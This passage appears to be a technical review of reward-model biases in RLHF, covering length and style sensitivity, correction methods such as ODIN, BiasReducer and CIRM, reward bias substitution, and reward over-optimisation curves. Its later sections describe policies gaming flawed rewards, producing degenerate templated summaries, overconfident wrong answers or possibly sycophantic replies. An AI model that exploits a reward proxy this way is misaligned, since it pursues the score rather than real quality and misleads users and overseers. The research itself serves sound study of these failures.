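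Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score, with 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Skywork's hard scores were lowest in maths (28.4%) and code (30.7%), where it was also worst at judging correctness. This fits the idea that reward models rely on style when they can't judge the content.

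Choosing the wrong answer in a hard comparison can be reasonable, because a 400-token answer with one inserted error may still contain more true information than a 40-token summary. The styles in the chat section also don't match perfectly, since the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones.

### Reward models trained on HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare a reward model trained on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference (general chat, STEM and code) with one trained on the multilingual part. The table shows how often each model picked the correct answer.

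| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Detailed | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Concise | Detailed and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Detailed | Detailed | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Detailed | Detailed and formatted | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The English and multilingual models are almost equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones when both answers are in the same style. Making only the wrong answer longer lowers accuracy by 24.8 percentage points for the English model and 6.4 for the multilingual one. When both answers are detailed, formatting only the wrong one lowers accuracy by 7.5 and 4.0 points, respectively. Length therefore matters more than formatting, as it did in the Chatbot Arena votes.

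Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. In all four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators' preferred responses were longer on average than the ones they rejected. The next table sets this difference beside the RM-Bench scores of a reward model trained on that part alone. (These scores give each question equal weight, while the figures above seem to give each subject equal weight, so the two tables don't match exactly.)

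| Training data | Preferred responses longer by | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 |

The part with the smallest difference in length produced the model least sensitive to style, and the part with the largest difference produced the most sensitive one. This suggests that length differences may contribute to style sensitivity, but there are only four data points, and the multilingual part also had a different contractor and annotators who expressed weaker preferences.

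Formatting doesn't follow the same pattern. Preferred responses in the multilingual part had 76.5% more bold markers and 263% more headings than rejected ones, the largest differences in the dataset, yet the multilingual model was less sensitive to formatting than the English one. The percentage for headings is so large because headings were rare, averaging 0.33 per preferred response and 0.09 per rejected one. Bold markers were much more common, averaging 3.0 and 1.7, so rarity can't explain the result for bold.

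The code-only model's hard score is low partly because NVIDIA asked for code to be checked for comments, which make a response longer. Comments are useful in software that other people will maintain, but RM-Bench's coding tasks are judged only on whether the code works.

### Why a weak correlation did not prevent the bias

In HelpSteer2, verbosity and response length both had correlations below 0.1 with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues saw as a good sign for reward models. They also argued that training a model to predict verbosity as a separate rating would help it distinguish verbosity from quality.

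Reward models trained on HelpSteer2's responses were sensitive to style. A Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 91.0% on easy comparisons and 64.5% on hard ones. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which NVIDIA built from the same data in 2024, scored 92.2% and 48.0%. The two models had different starting points and training methods, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the size of the bias.

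The correlation is a poor guide partly because it mixes responses to different prompts, whereas RLHF depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, and another has responses of 1,000 and 1,100 words. For both prompts, annotators rate the shorter response 2 for helpfulness and the longer one 3. Length predicts the higher-rated response perfectly within each prompt, but its correlation with helpfulness over all four responses is only 0.11.

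If annotators prefer longer responses to some kinds of prompt and shorter responses to others, these preferences can also cancel out in the overall correlation. A reward model that takes the prompt as input can still learn both, and may then reward padding on the kinds of prompt where annotators usually liked detail.

Length differences are also much larger in RM-Bench than in ordinary data. In the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, preferred responses average 1,803 characters and rejected ones 1,659. RM-Bench's chat section compares answers of about 40 tokens with answers about ten times as long. Even if each extra sentence raises the reward only slightly, a dozen may outweigh an error. RM-Bench therefore exaggerates the effect of style on typical pairs, but a policy can produce length differences this large during training.

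Tests on ordinary pairs can also miss the problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) split RewardBench's pairs by whether the chosen response was the longer or the shorter one. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a leading reward model on RewardBench, was right on 96.7% of pairs where the chosen response was longer and 95.7% where it was shorter, so the model seemed to have almost no length bias. On RM-Bench, the same model scored 92.8% on easy comparisons and 52.4% on hard ones.

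A bias may come from a very small part of the data. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding biased examples was enough to create a significant preference for particular formats, even when they made up less than 1% of the data. So few examples would hardly change an average over the whole dataset. When Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

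Predicting verbosity separately may have helped a little. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which predicts all five HelpSteer2 ratings, scored 81.0% on easy comparisons and 56.1% on hard ones, a smaller gap than most models had in 2024. But it was also by far the largest model near the top of the ranking. Liu and colleagues plotted its correctness and verbosity scores and found that the correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only for safety questions, while right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in maths and code. They conclude that the model fails to separate correctness from other factors. The overlap could equally mean that it can't identify correct solutions, whatever their length.

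### Reward models that penalise length

Developers have responded to these findings by choosing training data that doesn't favour long responses, and some seem to have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the expanded version.

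None of the five did. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually picked the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models, including some of the best available, preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long.

A mild penalty for tripling the length of a maths solution would be reasonable if both answers were correct, but here it makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. That is as much a bias as the original preference for length. A similar bias appeared in Liu and colleagues' 2024 results, where SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 69.4% on its hard ones.

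The older bias also persists. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five more reward models, which scored 44.6% to 60.0% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. On a set of Chatbot Arena votes where style conflicted with the voter's choice, the models agreed with the voters only 20.3% to 50.7% of the time. The low agreement probably overstates the problem, because some of those votes will have been careless.

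One of these models, with 22.9% agreement, belongs to the same Skywork series as three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. Reward models in this series may penalise long maths solutions and still favour elaborate chat responses. If so, a single figure for length bias would be misleading, and developers would have to measure the bias separately for each kind of task.

### Exclamation marks, bold type and confidence

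Shinoda and colleagues also tested other style features. FsfairX, an open reward model, was right on 90.8% of RewardBench pairs when the chosen response had more exclamation marks than the rejected one and 71.1% when it had fewer. The figures for the much larger INF model were 97.9% and 90.7%. FsfairX was right on 93.2% of pairs when the chosen response had more paragraphs and 75.6% when it had fewer. Its accuracy also fell from 94.0% to 66.7% when the chosen response had less bold type, but there were probably few such pairs, because every model tested scored exactly 66.67% or 100% on them. These comparisons are weaker evidence than RM-Bench because the pairs also differ in subject and difficulty.

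A confident tone has a large effect on reward models' preferences. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of correct and wrong answers. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of the correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Preferring the more direct of two correct answers is reasonable, but here the preference led models to choose wrong answers over correct ones. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. Training a policy on such a reward pushes it to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

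## Can the preference for length and style be removed?

Developers can make a reward model much less sensitive to length and formatting, and even a simple deduction for every extra character helps a lot. It is harder to show that a chat model trained on the corrected reward gives better answers. Some corrections only reverse the bias, and in one 2026 experiment a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate.

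### Changing the training data

Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data so that longer responses won only half of the pairs, but the correlation between reward and length hardly changed. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Singhal and colleagues' other changes to the data either made the reward model less accurate or left much of the correlation in place. Selecting data to remove the preference for length can also overcorrect, as it seems to have done with the newer reward models that mark down correct maths solutions for being long.

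*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, called RRM, which adds training pairs in which the losing response was written for a different prompt. A long, neatly formatted answer about wine stains loses if the question was about tax, so length and headings become less reliable signs of a good response. Liu and colleagues, who developed the BiasReducer method described below, fine-tuned five existing reward models this way. The models' accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

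### Rating verbosity separately

Wang and colleagues claimed that predicting verbosity as a separate rating would help a reward model distinguish it from quality. But the training doesn't force the model to separate them, because each output's loss depends only on the ratings for its own attribute. If annotators gave longer responses slightly higher helpfulness ratings, the helpfulness output can still learn to use length, even if the verbosity output is accurate.

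Testing the claim would require training two reward models from the same starting model on the same responses, one to predict only helpfulness and the other to predict verbosity as well. Researchers could then pad responses without adding content and compare how much each model's helpfulness score rises. NVIDIA trained a helpfulness-only model and a five-attribute model on the same data, but compared them on RewardBench, whose overall score doesn't isolate the effect of length.

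A developer could also replace NVIDIA's zero weight on verbosity with a negative one. At a weight of −0.2, with helpfulness still at 0.65, a response that is one point more verbose needs about 0.31 more points of helpfulness to get the same score. But this would penalise rich detail as well as repetition, since the verbosity rating doesn't separate them.

### Separate outputs for quality and length

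The reward model in *ODIN* has a loss that does push quality and length apart. Its final layer has two outputs, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so together they have to explain which response people chose. A second loss gives each output a different job:

|corr(quality output, length)| − corr(length output, length)

Length is the number of tokens, and corr is Pearson's correlation over a batch of responses. If the quality output has a correlation of 0.4 with length and the length output has a correlation of 0.7, this loss is −0.3. Its lowest possible value is −1, when the quality output has no correlation with length and the length output has a correlation of 1. A third loss keeps the two sets of weights at right angles, so that the outputs draw on different information from the network. After training the reward model, the developer discards the length output and trains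 the policy on the quality output.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues built this model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, with about 22,000 examples from Open Assistant. A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01. Accuracy on test pairs hardly suffered, but splitting the pairs by length gives a less flattering picture:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Two-output model |
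|---|---|---|
| People chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |

When people preferred the shorter response, the two-output model still agreed with them less than half the time. People chose the longer response in 66% of the pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer response in about 78% of pairs and the two-output model in about 73%. The quality output therefore picks the longer response more often than people do, although its correlation with length is almost zero. This is probably because the loss uses the correlation over a whole batch, which mixes responses to different prompts. HelpSteer2's low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was misleading because it also mixed responses to different prompts.

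Policies trained on the quality output still did better than those trained on an ordinary reward. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to 300 prompts with the starting model's. Because GPT-4 may itself favour long responses, *ODIN* compares the best score each method reached at each average length. The quality-output policies scored higher at average lengths of 210 tokens or more (the starting model averaged 220), even though the ordinary runs took more computation and could also use length penalties and caps on the reward. Eight college students then compared responses from policies matched for length, using 60 prompts for each comparison, and preferred the quality-output policies at all three lengths tested.

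### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so several groups have tried to correct existing ones instead. Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the network's internal representation, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping.

They start with correct solutions to school maths problems, each in a concise and an expanded version. For each solution, they record the list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score. They subtract the average list for the concise solutions from the average for the expanded ones. The result is a direction that mostly represents length, which they scale to have a length of 1 and call p. To score a new response with list h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

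h − (p · h) p

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 2) for concise solutions and (4, 6) for expanded ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). If the final layer's weights are 0.2 and 0.1, the concise average scores 0.4 and the expanded one 1.4. For the concise average, p · h is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2p leaves (−0.32, 0.24). For the expanded average, p · h is 7.2, and subtracting 7.2p leaves the same two numbers, so both averages now score −0.04. Real lists are much longer, and the remaining directions can still carry information about correctness.

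The correction significantly narrowed the accuracy gap between long and short correct answers. It weakened both the older DeBERTa model's preference for length and the newer models' penalty for it. Accuracy didn't fall on the concise answers, and any drop on RewardBench 2, a newer general test, wasn't significant.

The same method reduced the preference for confident wording. A corrected reward model scored the direct answer higher than a hedged one when it ranked the plain answers correctly, and scored the hedged answer higher when it ranked them wrongly. Sycophancy and the preference for the writing style of particular language models were harder to reduce. Fein and colleagues suggest that no single direction represents these biases well.

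In BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues edit the weights of the final layer instead of the response's list of numbers. If the final layer is linear, removing the same direction from either gives the same score. In the example above, the weights would become (0.08, −0.06), and both averages would again score −0.04.

BiasReducer learns a direction for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. It learns the length direction from natural differences in word count and from responses rewritten to be longer or shorter. It then makes the edit for each attribute as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the edits by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked edits. This step requires the new dataset's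 responses but no preference labels.

On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, almost twice the gain from RRM. On Chatbot Arena votes where style conflicted with the voter's choice, accuracy rose by 18 points, from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, acts on individual neurons throughout the network. They used 500 RewardBench examples to find the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type or words copied from the prompt. When the model scores a response, they fix these neurons at their median values, so the neurons can't contribute to a difference between two responses' scores.

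Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. The other fits a curve to the relation between reward and length and subtracts the curve. These are the RM-Bench results for two open reward models:

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
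| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Fitted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

For FsfairX, the fitted curve reversed the bias. The reward model did much better on elaborate correct answers before the correction, and much better on plain ones afterwards. Its accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 30 points, but its overall accuracy stayed the same. For GRM, the same method nearly closed the gap between elaborate and plain correct answers.

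CIRM avoids such trade-offs, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, but partly because it changes very little. On RewardBench pairs where the chosen response was the shorter one, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93% to only 78.02%. The search for the best settings selected about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons and about 21,000 of GRM's 1.2 million, which may be why GRM changed more.

### A mathematical guarantee

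Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to prove that a reward model can be free of a given bias. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response. Some depend on a measurable feature such as length, and the others are independent of it. Their first theorem is that a model can recover the independent variables, in some equivalent form, if changes in the feature affect the dependent ones in varied enough ways. A reward model trained only on the recovered variables can't respond to length.

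The guarantee is only as reliable as this division. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness isn't independent of length, so the method discards it along with the padding.

The second theorem covers biases that nobody has named or measured. It compares annotators who care about different things and keeps the variables they all rely on. This works only if every annotator responds to every aspect of real quality and no irrelevant feature influences all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all annotators would look the same as quality. A preference for length could well be such a bias.

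### Penalising length in training

The simplest correction is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward for each token or character, without changing the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO, including a stronger KL penalty and dropping responses above a length limit. *ODIN* reports that these changes didn't stop responses from getting longer and also lowered the reward. In its own runs, a deduction per token improved the results at a given length, but less than the two-output reward model did. NVIDIA likewise adjusted the judge's scores for length when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano.

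Shinoda and colleagues tested the corrections in training too. They had each corrected reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to about 60,000 prompts, and trained chat models on these pairs with DPO. These are the AlpacaEval results for Llama 3 8B with FsfairX:

| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
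| None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Fitted curve | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Without a correction, training made responses 20% longer. The length penalty prevented all of this growth, while CIRM prevented almost none of it. Shinoda and colleagues tried four combinations of chat model and reward model. In all four, the length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate but a lower ordinary win rate than training without a correction.

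Which result matters more depends on why the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, prefers long responses, and a language model's judgments can't settle that. If this preference is only a bias, the length-controlled figure is the better guide, and a one-line penalty works better than the more elaborate methods. If GPT-4-Turbo prefers long responses partly because they contain more useful information, the penalty has also removed some of that information.

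### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can make another worse, which they call reward bias substitution. Style features such as length and confidence tend to correlate, and each partly indicates quality. When a correction reduces the reward for one feature, the policy may exploit another instead.

A small example shows how it can happen. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations from the starting model's averages, and assume that both are normally distributed. Let the reward be a × length + b × confidence, and let ρ be the correlation between the two features in the starting model's responses. The ideal policy then has these averages:

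- length: (a + ρb) / β
- confidence: (b + ρa) / β

Suppose longer responses contain more hedging, so that ρ is −0.5, and let b and β both be 0.05. Only the reward for length changes:

| Reward for length (a) | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −0.05 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, and penalising length triples it, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. Confidence rises further because the policy now favours short responses, and the starting model's short responses are more confident than its long ones. If ρ were +0.5, removing the reward for length would lower confidence from 1.5 to 1.0, and if ρ were zero, confidence wouldn't change.

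A test on a fixed set of responses can miss this completely. It would show that the reward no longer depends on length and depends on confidence exactly as much as before. The outcome depends on ρ in the starting model, which a fixed test set doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other style features:

| True quality | Other features unchanged | Other features shift |
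|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A theorem shows that the same reward model, correction and test set can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the starting model. No score calculated on the fixed test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every response in the set. The theorem's framework covers any single-number reward, including rubric scores and automatic checks, so replacing preference labels with a rubric doesn't by itself rule out substitution. The theorem shows only that a fixed test can't guarantee success, not how often corrections fail in practice.

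### The experiments behind the objection

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
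| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and sycophancy both stayed the same within the margin of error. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the damage to both.

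It is less clear whether it did so by redirecting the policy towards confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The policy may have dropped hedges because they used tokens, and lost accuracy because it had fewer tokens to work out an answer. The classification above counts any shift in confidence as harmful substitution, but the loss of accuracy could have the same cause as an overcorrection.

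The penalty was also very large, at 8 points per 100 tokens. The policy gains by cutting 100 tokens even if the reward model's score drops by 7 points. With a 7-point gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer the longer response 99.9% of the time. Shinoda and colleagues' penalty comes to roughly 0.4 points per 100 tokens, though reward models use different scales. The Skywork developers had already selected their data to remove the preference for length, so there was less bias to correct.

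Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections, the fitted curve and the method of Fein and colleagues, on five reward models with best-of-n sampling. On AlpacaEval prompts, the fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. But within individual prompts, the four newest reward models ended up scoring shorter responses higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On maths problems, all five ended up scoring longer responses higher. Fein and colleagues' method still improved results for four of the five reward models.

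Length is linked to sycophancy as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment.

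### What a convincing test would include

Lamparth and colleagues want developers to test a correction on a policy's responses after optimisation, either by training or by best-of-n sampling. Developers should measure quality together with length, confidence and sycophancy, and use at least two different starting models. They should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the rewards, since a smaller spread has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. The test still covers only the features that developers thought to measure.

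By this standard, none of the 30 published corrections reviewed has enough evidence to count as a clear success. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the trained policy's results, but their effect on other style features wasn't reported. For the remaining 13, the policy's quality wasn't measured at all. The corrections with missing evidence haven't necessarily failed, and some of the 12 may well be successes.

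The policies in *ODIN* show no sign of the harm found in the GRPO experiment. Their TruthfulQA scores rose from 32.7% to about 34.6%, and their MMLU scores didn't change. But both tests were multiple-choice, and the harm in the GRPO experiment appeared only when the model had to produce its own answers, so these tests could have missed it.

Liu and colleagues come closer to the proposed test. They used BiasReducer's edited reward for best-of-n sampling and for GRPO training with two different starting models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the responses. Verbosity and sycophancy fell while judged quality held up. However, they tested only one of their five reward models this way, the one whose agreement with Arena voters had improved most. The judge also didn't rate confidence, so a policy that had become more confident and less accurate could have passed unless the judge noticed the errors.

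## How does response quality change as optimisation against a reward increases?

As training pushes a policy towards higher reward, the quality of its responses usually rises, levels off and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. Human ratings of summaries showed this pattern in 2020, and later experiments measured it with a large reward model in place of people. Larger reward models and more preference data reduce the decline, and ensembles of reward models have prevented it over the range tested. None of these remedies corrects the raters' own errors.

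### Summaries that people liked less

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used an early version of the InstructGPT recipe to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the finished 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the KL coefficient β to optimise some more strongly than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

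One of these policies had moved 250 nats from the starting model. For a 50-token summary, that is 5 nats per token, so the policy typically gives each token it writes about 150 times the probability that the starting model does. In one post, a 28-year-old man writes that he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a misspelt, abusive plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a room-mate's rent follow almost the same template, including the spelling mistakes.

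The reward models had seemed reliable on ordinary text. The 6.7-billion-parameter version nearly always scored a summary above a copy with the people's roles reversed, but it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. Such weaknesses hardly matter when people write the summaries, because few people repeat a title, but a policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

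Over-optimisation also occurs with simpler measures such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to maximise ROUGE, human preference for the summaries peaked earlier and at a much lower level than it did with the learned reward models. ROUGE scores matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models, but in only about 50% when the summaries came from policies trained on human feedback.

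### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole curve with human raters is expensive because each point requires many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead. They scored pairs of responses with this gold model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the responses with the gold model.

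One of their test prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters picked from larger and larger samples.

| Responses sampled | Answer picked | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
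| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward cannot fall as the sample grows, but the gold reward goes up and down. The gold reward follows a smooth curve when averaged over many prompts.

### The two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the starting policy averages zero, and found that these formulas fit the average gold reward:

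- Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. A higher a makes the gold reward rise faster, and a higher b makes over-optimisation start sooner.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at a² / 4b, when d = a / 2b. (One caption in the paper gives a / 2b as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, this takes about 1,400 samples.

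| Samples | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, 16 samples give 79% of the largest possible gain, and the curve is so flat near its peak that 60,000 samples do about as well as 100. Losing the whole gain would take 200 billion samples per prompt, and computing costs would stop a developer long before that.

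Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples. The formula then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a developer can keep training. Under its formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the peak is 0.90, reached when d is about 4.5, or 20 nats. The reward falls to 0.70 at 60 nats, and the whole gain is gone at 148 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

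Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling are hard to compare by KL divergence. They looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labellers, who judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n sampling to be about equally good at the same average reward, even though the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model.

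### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The gold reward therefore didn't rise faster at first with larger proxies, but it rose for longer.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on test pairs. Training on 2,000 comparisons once gave 0.686, training on them four times gave 0.684, and training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

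Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that policy size mattered less than expected. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its responses were better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are small by current standards.

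### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for high noise. If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, each extra point of proxy reward adds, on average, 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3 of a point of gold reward. The gold reward therefore keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy reward.

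The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the responses change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns to favour length without limit, even after extra length stops improving an answer. They expect this kind of error to cause most of the decline. It would also explain why b is lower for larger proxies, which may learn patterns that hold for a wider range of responses. They didn't test this explanation directly.

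### A law for the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best quality that a developer can reach with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Up to a constant factor, they find that the gain is

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. When N is large, the best of N random responses has a gold reward about σ√(2 log N) above average, so each doubling of N adds less than the one before. Since log N is close to K, the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling, the gain grows with the square root of K.

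Preference data sets a second limit. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about the others. Only some fraction p of these responses will be relevant to a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

For example, suppose M is 40,000, roughly the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, and p is 0.01. The logarithm of 801 is 6.7, so a KL budget above 6.7 nats doesn't raise the limit. Developers can't easily apply this rule, because p is a theoretical quantity that nobody has measured for a real dataset.

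To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data had 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached.

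For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. More data therefore brings rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √log M and the data are equally good, going from HelpSteer2-Preference's 7,118 pairs to HelpSteer3-Preference's 40,476 would raise the gain by only about 9%.

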